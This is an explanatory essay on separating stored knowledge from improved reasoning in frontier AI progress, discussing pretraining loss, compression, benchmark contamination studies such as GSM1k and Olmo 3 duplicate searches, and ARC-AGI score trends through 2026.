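# Separating Stored Knowledge from Better Reasoning in the Progress of Frontier AI Models

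## What is being separated, and why the split is hard to measure

Frontier AI models, the most capable systems at any given time, score higher each year on tests of science, mathematics and programming. A newer model may score higher because it has stored more facts and worked solutions from its training, or because it is better at working out answers that were not in its training data. Most questions draw on both knowledge and reasoning, so a score alone rarely shows which improved. The difference matters for forecasting because a model that could only recall would be limited to what people had already written down.

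### How developers train and score the models

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first stage, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is called the base model, and all later training is called post-training. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training process makes successful attempts more likely. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its model R1. The model produced several attempts at each question,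 an automatic check scored only the final answers, and training adjusted the parameters to make the attempts with correct answers more likely.

Models with this kind of training usually write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text written reasoning, or chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, it began as a prompting trick in 2022, when users got better answers to simple logic and maths problems by asking a model to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, in 2024, was the first model to do this without being asked.

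Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1 and about 0.7 if it is 0.5. The pretraining loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens. Developers compute it on text that they kept out of training. For example, OpenAI measured 13 base models on a held-out sample of its own code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

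Loss measures how well a model predicts. To measure success at tasks, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or assignments with known answers. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one fitted score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026. That 11.5-point gain could come from more knowledge, better reasoning or a mix of the two.

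### Stored knowledge, reasoning and the methods in between

Stored knowledge is the facts and previously seen solutions that a model holds in its parameters and can reproduce with little intermediate work. Reasoning combines or transforms information over several steps to derive an answer that the parameters do not hold. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction, based on how much inference, calculation or comparison is needed to get from the question to the answer. Giving the year a novelist was born takes almost none, while working out which of two novelists was older when her first book came out takes four dates, two subtractions and a comparison. Wang and colleagues treat knowledge and reasoning as ends of a continuum, because most tasks need some of each.

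This definition depends on how a model reaches an answer, which the answer itself seldom shows. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gives an everyday example in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). Interviewers used to ask job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates had to think about it. Once the question appeared in collections of interview questions, a good answer mostly showed that the candidate had studied such a collection. A language model's training data includes more of these collections than any candidate could read.

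Procedural knowledge, meaning learned methods for solving a kind of problem, lies between the two. A person who multiplies 4,738 by 6,291 has almost certainly never seen the product, but can work it out with a method memorized at school. RL seems to produce a good deal of this knowledge. Kambhampati and colleagues describe post-training as "compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their account, a checker picks out the attempts that worked and training writes their pattern into the parameters, so the model then reaches a correct solution in fewer tries. They point to two limits. The base model must already produce a correct solution now and then, or the checker has nothing to select. And a model trained on problems of one size, such as multiplications with a certain number of digits, quickly gets worse at larger ones, which suggests that it has only partly learned the method.

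A gain from either pretraining or RL may be a gain in knowledge or in reasoning, because pretraining text contains millions of worked solutions and RL stores methods in the model's parameters. Equating pretraining with knowledge and RL with reasoning is still a useful rule of thumb. Raschka comes close to it when he writes that pretraining equips the model with knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

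Psychologists made a similar division long before language models existed. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) cites the 1971 version of Raymond Cattell's theory, which distinguishes crystallized from fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence covers abilities that people acquire through experience, such as reading and writing, while fluid intelligence is the capacity to deal with problems for which experience offers no ready answer. The two divisions don't match exactly, because crystallized intelligence includes procedural knowledge, such as how to read, along with stored knowledge.

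### Three readings of recent progress

Kambhampati has argued more persistently than anyone that the gains come from wider coverage of training data. He calls what language models do "approximate retrieval". A model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, so it blends its sources and, unlike a database, cannot guarantee an exact copy of any of them. On this account, a newer model scores higher because more of the questions resemble its training data, which includes the worked solutions added in post-training. In 2024 he saw no compelling reason to believe that the models reason at all, but in 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that they fall somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He suggested that written reasoning works like mumbling to jog one's memory, in that the words make the right continuation more probable and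 their meaning may be incidental. His laboratory had replaced correct intermediate steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task. That result is evidence against treating the written steps as a record of how the model got its answer, but it does not settle whether the network derived the answer in some other way.

Chollet's paper gives a general reason to suspect coverage. It distinguishes skill, which is performance at a task, from intelligence, which it defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. This measure accounts for what developers built into the system (its priors), how much training data it had (its experience) and how far the new tasks are from both. Developers can use priors or training data to raise a system's skill without raising its intelligence. For example, a lookup table could store good actions for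 many situations and respond to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries, it would master any video game that can generate unlimited training data, but its ability to generalize would never grow because its rule for similarity would stay the same. Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and when OpenAI opened it to the public, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days.

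In 2019 Chollet thought that deep learning systems generally resembled a lookup table. He allowed that later methods might generalize more strongly, but said that high skill alone could not show that they did. His argument sets a standard of proof without judging whether the models of 2026 meet it. He published his ARC puzzles, which need little prior knowledge, to apply that standard.

Others credit better reasoning. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model was "reasoning like a human would". He dismissed well-known negative results from Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in models now obsolete. Bubeck and Kambhampati agree that the models produce correct new results but disagree about the mechanism. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry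 About the Vase, reaches a related conclusion in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so he attributes the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He adds that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. His inference is reasonable, but gains from post-training need not come from better reasoning. If RL mainly stores methods, Kambhampati could accept Mowshowitz's whole account and still call the result retrieval.

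On the remaining reading, stored knowledge and reasoning are not two separate things. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the various techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data. Greene (2026) explains the equivalence in *Compression and Intelligence*. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions therefore produce a shorter file. Greene tested this on English news articles from 2026, published a year after the release of the Qwen3 models he used. The standard compressor gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters needed 0.80,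 and one with 14 billion needed 0.60.

Since the articles were newer than the models, none of this saving came from storing them. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, found that Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, compressed pieces of images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the PNG image format. Stored facts from text can hardly explain this result. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that benchmark scores rise almost linearly with how well a model compresses outside text. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) supports this link with a proof that good next-token predictors are equivalent to good compressors of a particular, order-preserving kind.

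The strength of this reading is that one measure covers both knowledge and reasoning, but that also makes it hard to divide progress between them. To predict the word after "the capital of Mongolia is", a model needs a fact. To predict the number after a long sum, it needs a calculation. Success at either lowers the same average loss, so the loss alone doesn't show which ability improved. Two abilities with a common origin can also grow at different speeds. In Greene's accounting, a fair comparison must also count the size of the program that unpacks the file, because otherwise the program could simply contain the text. With its parameters included, the smallest Qwen3 model needs 4,801 bits for each byte of his one-megabyte news sample, and he estimates that it would overtake zstd, another standard compressor, only at about 2.88 gigabytes of text. This is close to Chollet's complaint about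 bought skill, since good prediction depends on stored material that the loss figure doesn't count.

### Why a share is not a simple number

Even if the two abilities are distinct and we have perfect information, there may be no single answer to what percentage of a gain came from each. Suppose a question needs two facts and one inference. A model supplies each fact with probability k and makes the inference with probability r, all independently, so its expected score is k²r. An older model with k = 0.6 and r = 0.5 scores 0.18, and a newer one with k = 0.9 and r = 0.8 scores 0.648, a gain of 0.468.

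Knowledge accounts for 48% of the gain if it is raised first, taking the score from 0.18 to 0.405. It accounts for 77% if reasoning is raised first, because reasoning takes the score only to 0.288 and knowledge then takes it to 0.648. Nothing in the two models favours either order. The shares differ because 29% of the gain (0.135) occurs only when both factors rise, and this method credits it to whichever factor is raised second.

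Taking logarithms removes the dependence on order because it turns the product into a sum. The score grew by a factor of 3.6, with knowledge contributing a factor of 2.25 and reasoning a factor of 1.6. The logarithm of 2.25 is 63% of the logarithm of 3.6, so knowledge accounts for 63% of the growth on a log scale.

| Way of dividing the gain | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge raised first | 48% | 52% |
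| Knowledge raised second | 77% | 23% |
| Logarithmic scale | 63% | 37% |

The logarithmic figure depends on the test as much as on the models. If the same two models, unchanged, answer questions that need one fact and two inferences, the score is kr², and the share of knowledge on the same scale drops from 63% to 30%. The more facts a benchmark requires relative to inference steps, the more of the improvement is attributed to knowledge rather than reasoning.

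Contamination, the presence of test questions or close equivalents in the training data, makes the split even harder to measure. If a model holds complete solutions to a fraction s of the questions, its score becomes s + (1 − s)k²r. With k and r at their old values of 0.6 and 0.5, setting s to 0.57 raises the score from 0.18 to about 0.648, which matches the better model's gain. The copies don't have to be verbatim. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) studies semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test item but are enough to teach its solution, and connects its findings to Kambhampati's approximate retrieval.

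### Holding one factor fixed

The practical remedy is to hold one factor constant and measure the other. In the example, an examiner could print both facts in the question. Knowledge then no longer limits either model, and the scores become 0.5 and 0.8, the values of r. Asking for the facts alone gives 0.6 and 0.9, the values of k. These figures still do not give each ability a unique share of the gain, but they show how much each has improved, which is more useful. The separation is less clean in real tests, because printing the facts also reveals which facts matter, and working that out may have been a large part of the reasoning.

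Kambhampati's group kept the required reasoning the same but removed the familiar wording. They used Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld changes only the names of the objects and actions. The renaming does not hinder conventional planning programs. The group reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems and 1 of 600 renamed ones, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 587 and 317.

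Almost all of GPT-4's success therefore depended on familiar names, while more than half of o1-preview's remained without them. More text about stacking blocks is very unlikely to explain this. Better reasoning could, but so could a stored method for searching through plans, which would count as procedural knowledge. o1-preview may also have been exposed to the renamed puzzles themselves, since the group had published its test set in 2023, the year before o1 appeared.

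## Test questions with near-copies in the training data

Contamination raises a score without any improvement in reasoning, and it becomes more likely the longer a test has been public. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the 52 benchmarks on which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported their models' scores. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them, and 60% of the remaining 25 dated from 2025. Models quickly reach high scores on older tests, which could mean that they reason better or that the questions have leaked into their training data. Deveci and Ataman write that the main cause is "generally unknown". Researchers have tried to identify it by comparing scores on published questions with scores on questions that the models cannot have seen.

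### Rewriting a known test

The first large comparisons used GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95% on it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model. The team kept this set, called GSM1k, private.

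The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. The team matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Others tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test also tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorized it. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization had added only a few points to its score.

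The frontier models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Either their developers had filtered the training data more carefully, or the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data only for its largest model.

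*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8k problems into templates and automatically generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps. Google's Gemma2-9b fell from 87.0% on the original problems to 79.1% on the new versions, and Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%. Stronger models' scores changed much less: GPT-4o went from 95.0% to 94.9%, o1-mini from 93.0% to 94.5% and o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%.

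Even the larger drops are less certain than they look. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 87% has a standard error of about 3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

The team also made the problems harder by adding two conditions to each. The version of Gemma2-9b trained to follow instructions then scored 41.8%, while o1-preview still scored 94.0%. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores more, and o1-preview fell to 77.4%. In one problem about picking kiwis, five of them were described as smaller than average, and o1-mini subtracted those five from the total. Stored answers don't explain this mistake. It looks more like a habit learned from school problems, in which nearly every number matters.

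Writing new questions for a test detects stored answers much better than stored methods. A new problem about the price of shares closely resembles many older ones, and a model that has learned a method for the whole type will do equally well on GSM8k and GSM1k. The small drops in frontier models' scores rule out heavy reliance on the exact questions, but they don't show how much of the models' performance comes from training on very similar ones. Researchers have to search the training data to find that out.

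### Searching the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues could do this with Olmo 3 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. They searched that data for semantic duplicates of questions from MBPP, a test made up of short Python exercises for beginners, and CodeForces, a test made up of harder problems from programming competitions.

The team began the search with an embedding model, which turns a passage of text into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of text, including a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data. For each test problem, they selected 100 passages from among the most similar 0.1% in each of five datasets. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each passage posed the same task, a more general one, or one that supplied the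 key idea. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that Flash flagged.

The team found at least one semantic duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP problem. They regard these figures as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates. On 190 human-labelled pairs, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

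The judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had rejected. A problem needs only one accepted passage to count as having a duplicate, so even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 unrelated passages would produce at least one false duplicate for 63% of problems. The second check should remove many of these errors, and the MBPP result hardly depends on them, because the closest passage is a duplicate for about 90% of its problems. For CodeForces that share is only 28%, so the figure of 76% is less reliable.

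The word "duplicate" also covers a wide range of similarity. Some pairs are nearly the same text. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and the training data contains a one-line function that does this in another programming language. Others are less alike. In a different exercise, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any stretch of a string of zeros and ones. Its duplicate is about finding the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The same method solves both, but it takes some reasoning to notice that each zero can count as +1 and each one as −1.

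In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates and 43% of the MBPP duplicates, the problem statements differ and only the algorithm is the same. Much of what the search found is therefore a source of procedural knowledge, and only a minority consists of stored answers.

Developers filter test questions out of their training data, but most of their published methods compare strings of characters or words. GPT-3's filter, for example, looked for sequences of 13 words that also occurred in a test. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several such filters on the duplicates they had found. The best one, GPT-4's search for matching strings of 50 characters, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. A duplicate with a new story or in a different programming language shares few long strings with the test question, even when the solution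 is identical.

String filters can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a test of logic-grid puzzles, was in Olmo 3's RL data word for word. The Olmo team has since corrected this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the RL stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3, or training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They split each test in half and trained the model on one half, the seen items, using exact copies in some runs and semantic duplicates made for the purpose in others. For the logic and mystery puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the model to learn from. They then tested the model on both halves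 and on a control benchmark from a similar field.

A rise on the seen half alone would suggest memorized answers. The team calls a rise on both halves but not on the control "shallow generalization". A rise on all three would suggest a broader skill.

The third test in these experiments, MuSR, consists of 250 murder mysteries, each built by a program from a tree of clues. Its semantic duplicates tell a new story but keep the essential reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the most heavily altered duplicates for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

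| Test and added training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, none | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MBPP, none | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| ZebraLogic, none | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
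| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |

On MuSR, the gain of more than 20 points was the same on both halves. The model seems to have learned how to work through this kind of mystery, because if it had mainly stored answers, it would have done better on the items it had seen. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered, since accuracy reached only about 82% when a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote them.

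MBPP shows both effects. Exact copies added 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, the pattern expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates added less than exact copies on the seen half but more on the unseen half. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered kind lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. These results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the test.

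The team also trained the model on passages close to the test items in embedding space but not duplicates of them, and scores hardly rose. They conclude that duplication causes the gains and that a shared topic is not enough. This comparison is weak for MuSR, because Olmo 3's data contained nothing like MuSR's murder mysteries. Scores rose equally on the two halves, which suggests that practice on any MuSR puzzles would have helped about as much as duplicates of particular ones.

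These experiments used far more duplicates than training data would normally contain, so the team estimated a natural rate. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages for an MBPP problem were real duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. The team then fine-tuned three base models on 9,500 ordinary examples and 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR puzzles. There were four duplicates for each of 125 puzzles, which matches the estimated rate. After ten passes through the data, these models did better on the unseen puzzles than models trained on clean data.

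| Base model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

The Olmo result is the weakest of the three. Its two versions were level after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The gain is only 5 points when measured against the clean version's score at five passes. Alibaba's two Qwen models provide stronger evidence because their clean versions also improved with training.

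The word "natural" also needs qualifying. The rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, which are very common online, and the team found far fewer duplicates for each CodeForces problem. They applied the rate to a test that had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. The rate of 4 in 10,000 also applies to each puzzle separately. Because 125 puzzles had duplicates at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, and the models trained on them ten times.

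### How far the result carries to frontier models

The three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and started from middling scores. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) notes that inflation depends jointly on how much of a test a model has seen, how the exposure works and how much room the score has to rise. A model that already scores 95%, for example, cannot gain 11 points. A stronger model may also gain less from practice on a type of puzzle it can already solve, as the GSM1k results suggest. However, frontier developers train on much more text and often deliberately produce rephrased material, so their data probably contains more duplicates than Olmo 3's.

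The evidence that the gains are shallow is also weak, because only one of the controls could readily have shown a transfer of skill, and that one did. Guessing on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, gives about 24%, and Olmo 3 scored 28%. A model that can barely do a test may not show an improvement in a related skill. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic grids to help with science. The best-matched control was HumanEval, which consists of short Python tasks like those in MBPP. Scores on it rose by almost 12 points after training on MBPP duplicates.

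A gain on unseen puzzles shows some generalization, because the model has learned a method and applies it to new cases, as a student does after a week of practice papers. It would be wrong to call the whole gain false, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their work as a debunking. The score is misleading when people take it as a measure of general reasoning. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a model can write short Python programs.

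Contamination explains a rise in scores from one model to the next only if the newer model has seen more duplicates or gains more from them. If both gain 10 points, the difference between their scores stays the same. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that contamination has grown along with training data, which is plausible, but they measured it for only one generation of one model. Their experiments show that duplicates can raise a score by about 10 points under some conditions, but not how much of any frontier model's improvement came from duplicates.

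### Reinforcement learning on remembered problems

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. In 2025 several groups reported that RL improved the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so the gains had to come from something the models already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gains came from memorized test questions.

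When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5-Math-7B came out, its figures fell to 0% and 2%.

The team also explains how random rewards could bring out remembered answers. The effects of these rewards mostly cancel out, except at the limits that the RL algorithm places on each update. The algorithm pushes a token's probability back toward its starting value if it has risen or fallen by more than a fifth. A token that starts at 0.85 can never rise by a fifth, because its probability would then be 1.02. The algorithm can therefore only push it up, so tokens that were already likely become more likely.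 Remembered answers consist largely of such tokens. At a starting probability of 0.5, the algorithm can push in both directions and the bias disappears.

For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, which no training data could contain. They repeated the RL experiment on problems of five and ten steps. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model.

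Only part of the apparent progress from RL therefore disappeared on clean problems. For Qwen2.5, a higher MATH-500 score after RL is poor evidence of better reasoning, because random rewards can also raise the score. But correct rewards still improved the model's results on problems it could not have memorized, though researchers dispute whether such gains are new abilities. The gains on long sums show that RL can make a model apply known steps more reliably, but they are little evidence about problems where the hard part is finding the right approach.

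### Estimates for frontier models

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) provides direct evidence from frontier models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model must repair the code, and hidden tests check the result. The original repairs are also public, so they can easily end up in training data.

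OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each task to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than the task's ID.

Recall of this kind proves exposure but doesn't show how much it raised the score. The benchmark's faulty tasks allow a rough estimate. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed, and found faulty tests or descriptions in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a particular name that the description never mentions, and a model can sometimes pass such a test by remembering the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included details from the project's release notes.

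If memory explains all 31, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score. This is an inference from OpenAI's count. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the missing details, or larger, because memory may also have helped with tasks that had no faults. Still, 6 points is as much as the best score on this test rose in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting it, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

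*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found no clear inflation of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition exam from February 2025. Only models released after the exam could have trained on its questions. The team predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and checked whether the later models did better than predicted. Across 90 models, they did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

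This result is evidence against a large effect from the exam's own questions, though a modest one could go unnoticed. The comparison also relies on MATH-500, which was public before any of the models came out. If the newer models had also been trained on more of MATH-500, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which would hide some of the inflation.

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. The same kind of questioning had found much less recall on that test, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Remembered repairs are unlikely to explain most of that 57-point rise. Semantic duplicates could explain more of it, but outsiders cannot check this while developers keep their training data private.

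## Puzzles that need little stored knowledge

A test designer who cannot inspect a model's training data can write questions that depend on it as little as possible. Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are the best-known attempt. Chollet published the first version, and ARC Prize, a foundation he later co-founded, has released two more. The best scores on both of these later versions have risen from almost 0% to nearly 100%.

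### How ARC-AGI removes knowledge

A task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and a last grid without a partner. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to draw the missing grid.

Here is a made-up task of this kind. In the first pair, the left grid contains a large red shape, a small blue one and a small green one, and the right grid contains only the red shape. The rule could be "keep red" or "keep the largest". In the second pair, the largest shape is blue, and only the blue shape remains, so "keep red" is wrong. In the third pair, the largest shape is in a different corner, so position doesn't matter either. The largest shape in the last grid is yellow, a colour that appears in none of the pairs. The answer is that grid with only the yellow shape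 left.

A solver only has to see touching cells as one object and compare sizes, and no fact about the world helps here. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call such abilities core knowledge, which children typically acquire before age four. Each task has its own rule, and official scores come from tasks that the foundation doesn't publish. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

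This design removes the need for stored facts and makes stored answers unlikely, but procedural knowledge can still help. A model that has practised on thousands of grid puzzles has learned to try "keep the largest" early. Very small systems can solve some of these puzzles without broad knowledge or general reasoning. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters that trains only on the puzzle it is solving and solves 20% of an ARC-AGI-1 test set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, reaches 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

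ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the same format but requires longer chains of reasoning. In the made-up task, the rule might now be to keep the largest shape and rotate it a quarter turn for each hole in the smallest one. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by experiment. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for games that were too similar, which they defined as two games that a single program could solve while being at least 50% shorter than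 two separate programs.

The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap, and later levels count for more. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1%. A model can score 70% by finishing every level with 19% more actions than the baseline, so that score doesn't necessarily mean it failed 30% of the levels.

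### The rise in scores

ARC Prize reported in 2024 that GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 and o1-preview scored 18%. That December, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% for an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained on the public ARC tasks. OpenAI later released a different version of o3, which scored 3% on the harder puzzles of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

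The table shows the results on the two newer tests. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date | Test | Model and conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
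| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of four models at launch | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, official setup | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |
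| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% |

The November figures come from Mowshowitz's blog. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's year-end results, gives a slightly higher 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The strict formula only partly explains the low scores at launch. The foundation stops a run after about five times as many actions as a human takes, and a level finished at that limit still earns 4%, so models that scored under 1% overall must have left most levels unfinished.

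More world knowledge can hardly explain the rise. The foundation wrote in March 2026 that the newest base models, used without reasoning steps, still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. Those models had stored far more knowledge than GPT-3, which scored 0% in 2020. The remaining explanations are practice on similar puzzles, more computation, better software around the model, and better reasoning.

### Practice on similar puzzles

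The foundation believes that practice raised scores on the first two versions. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff gave the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. The model's written reasoning still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC tasks do. The foundation concludes that ARC data is well represented in the model.

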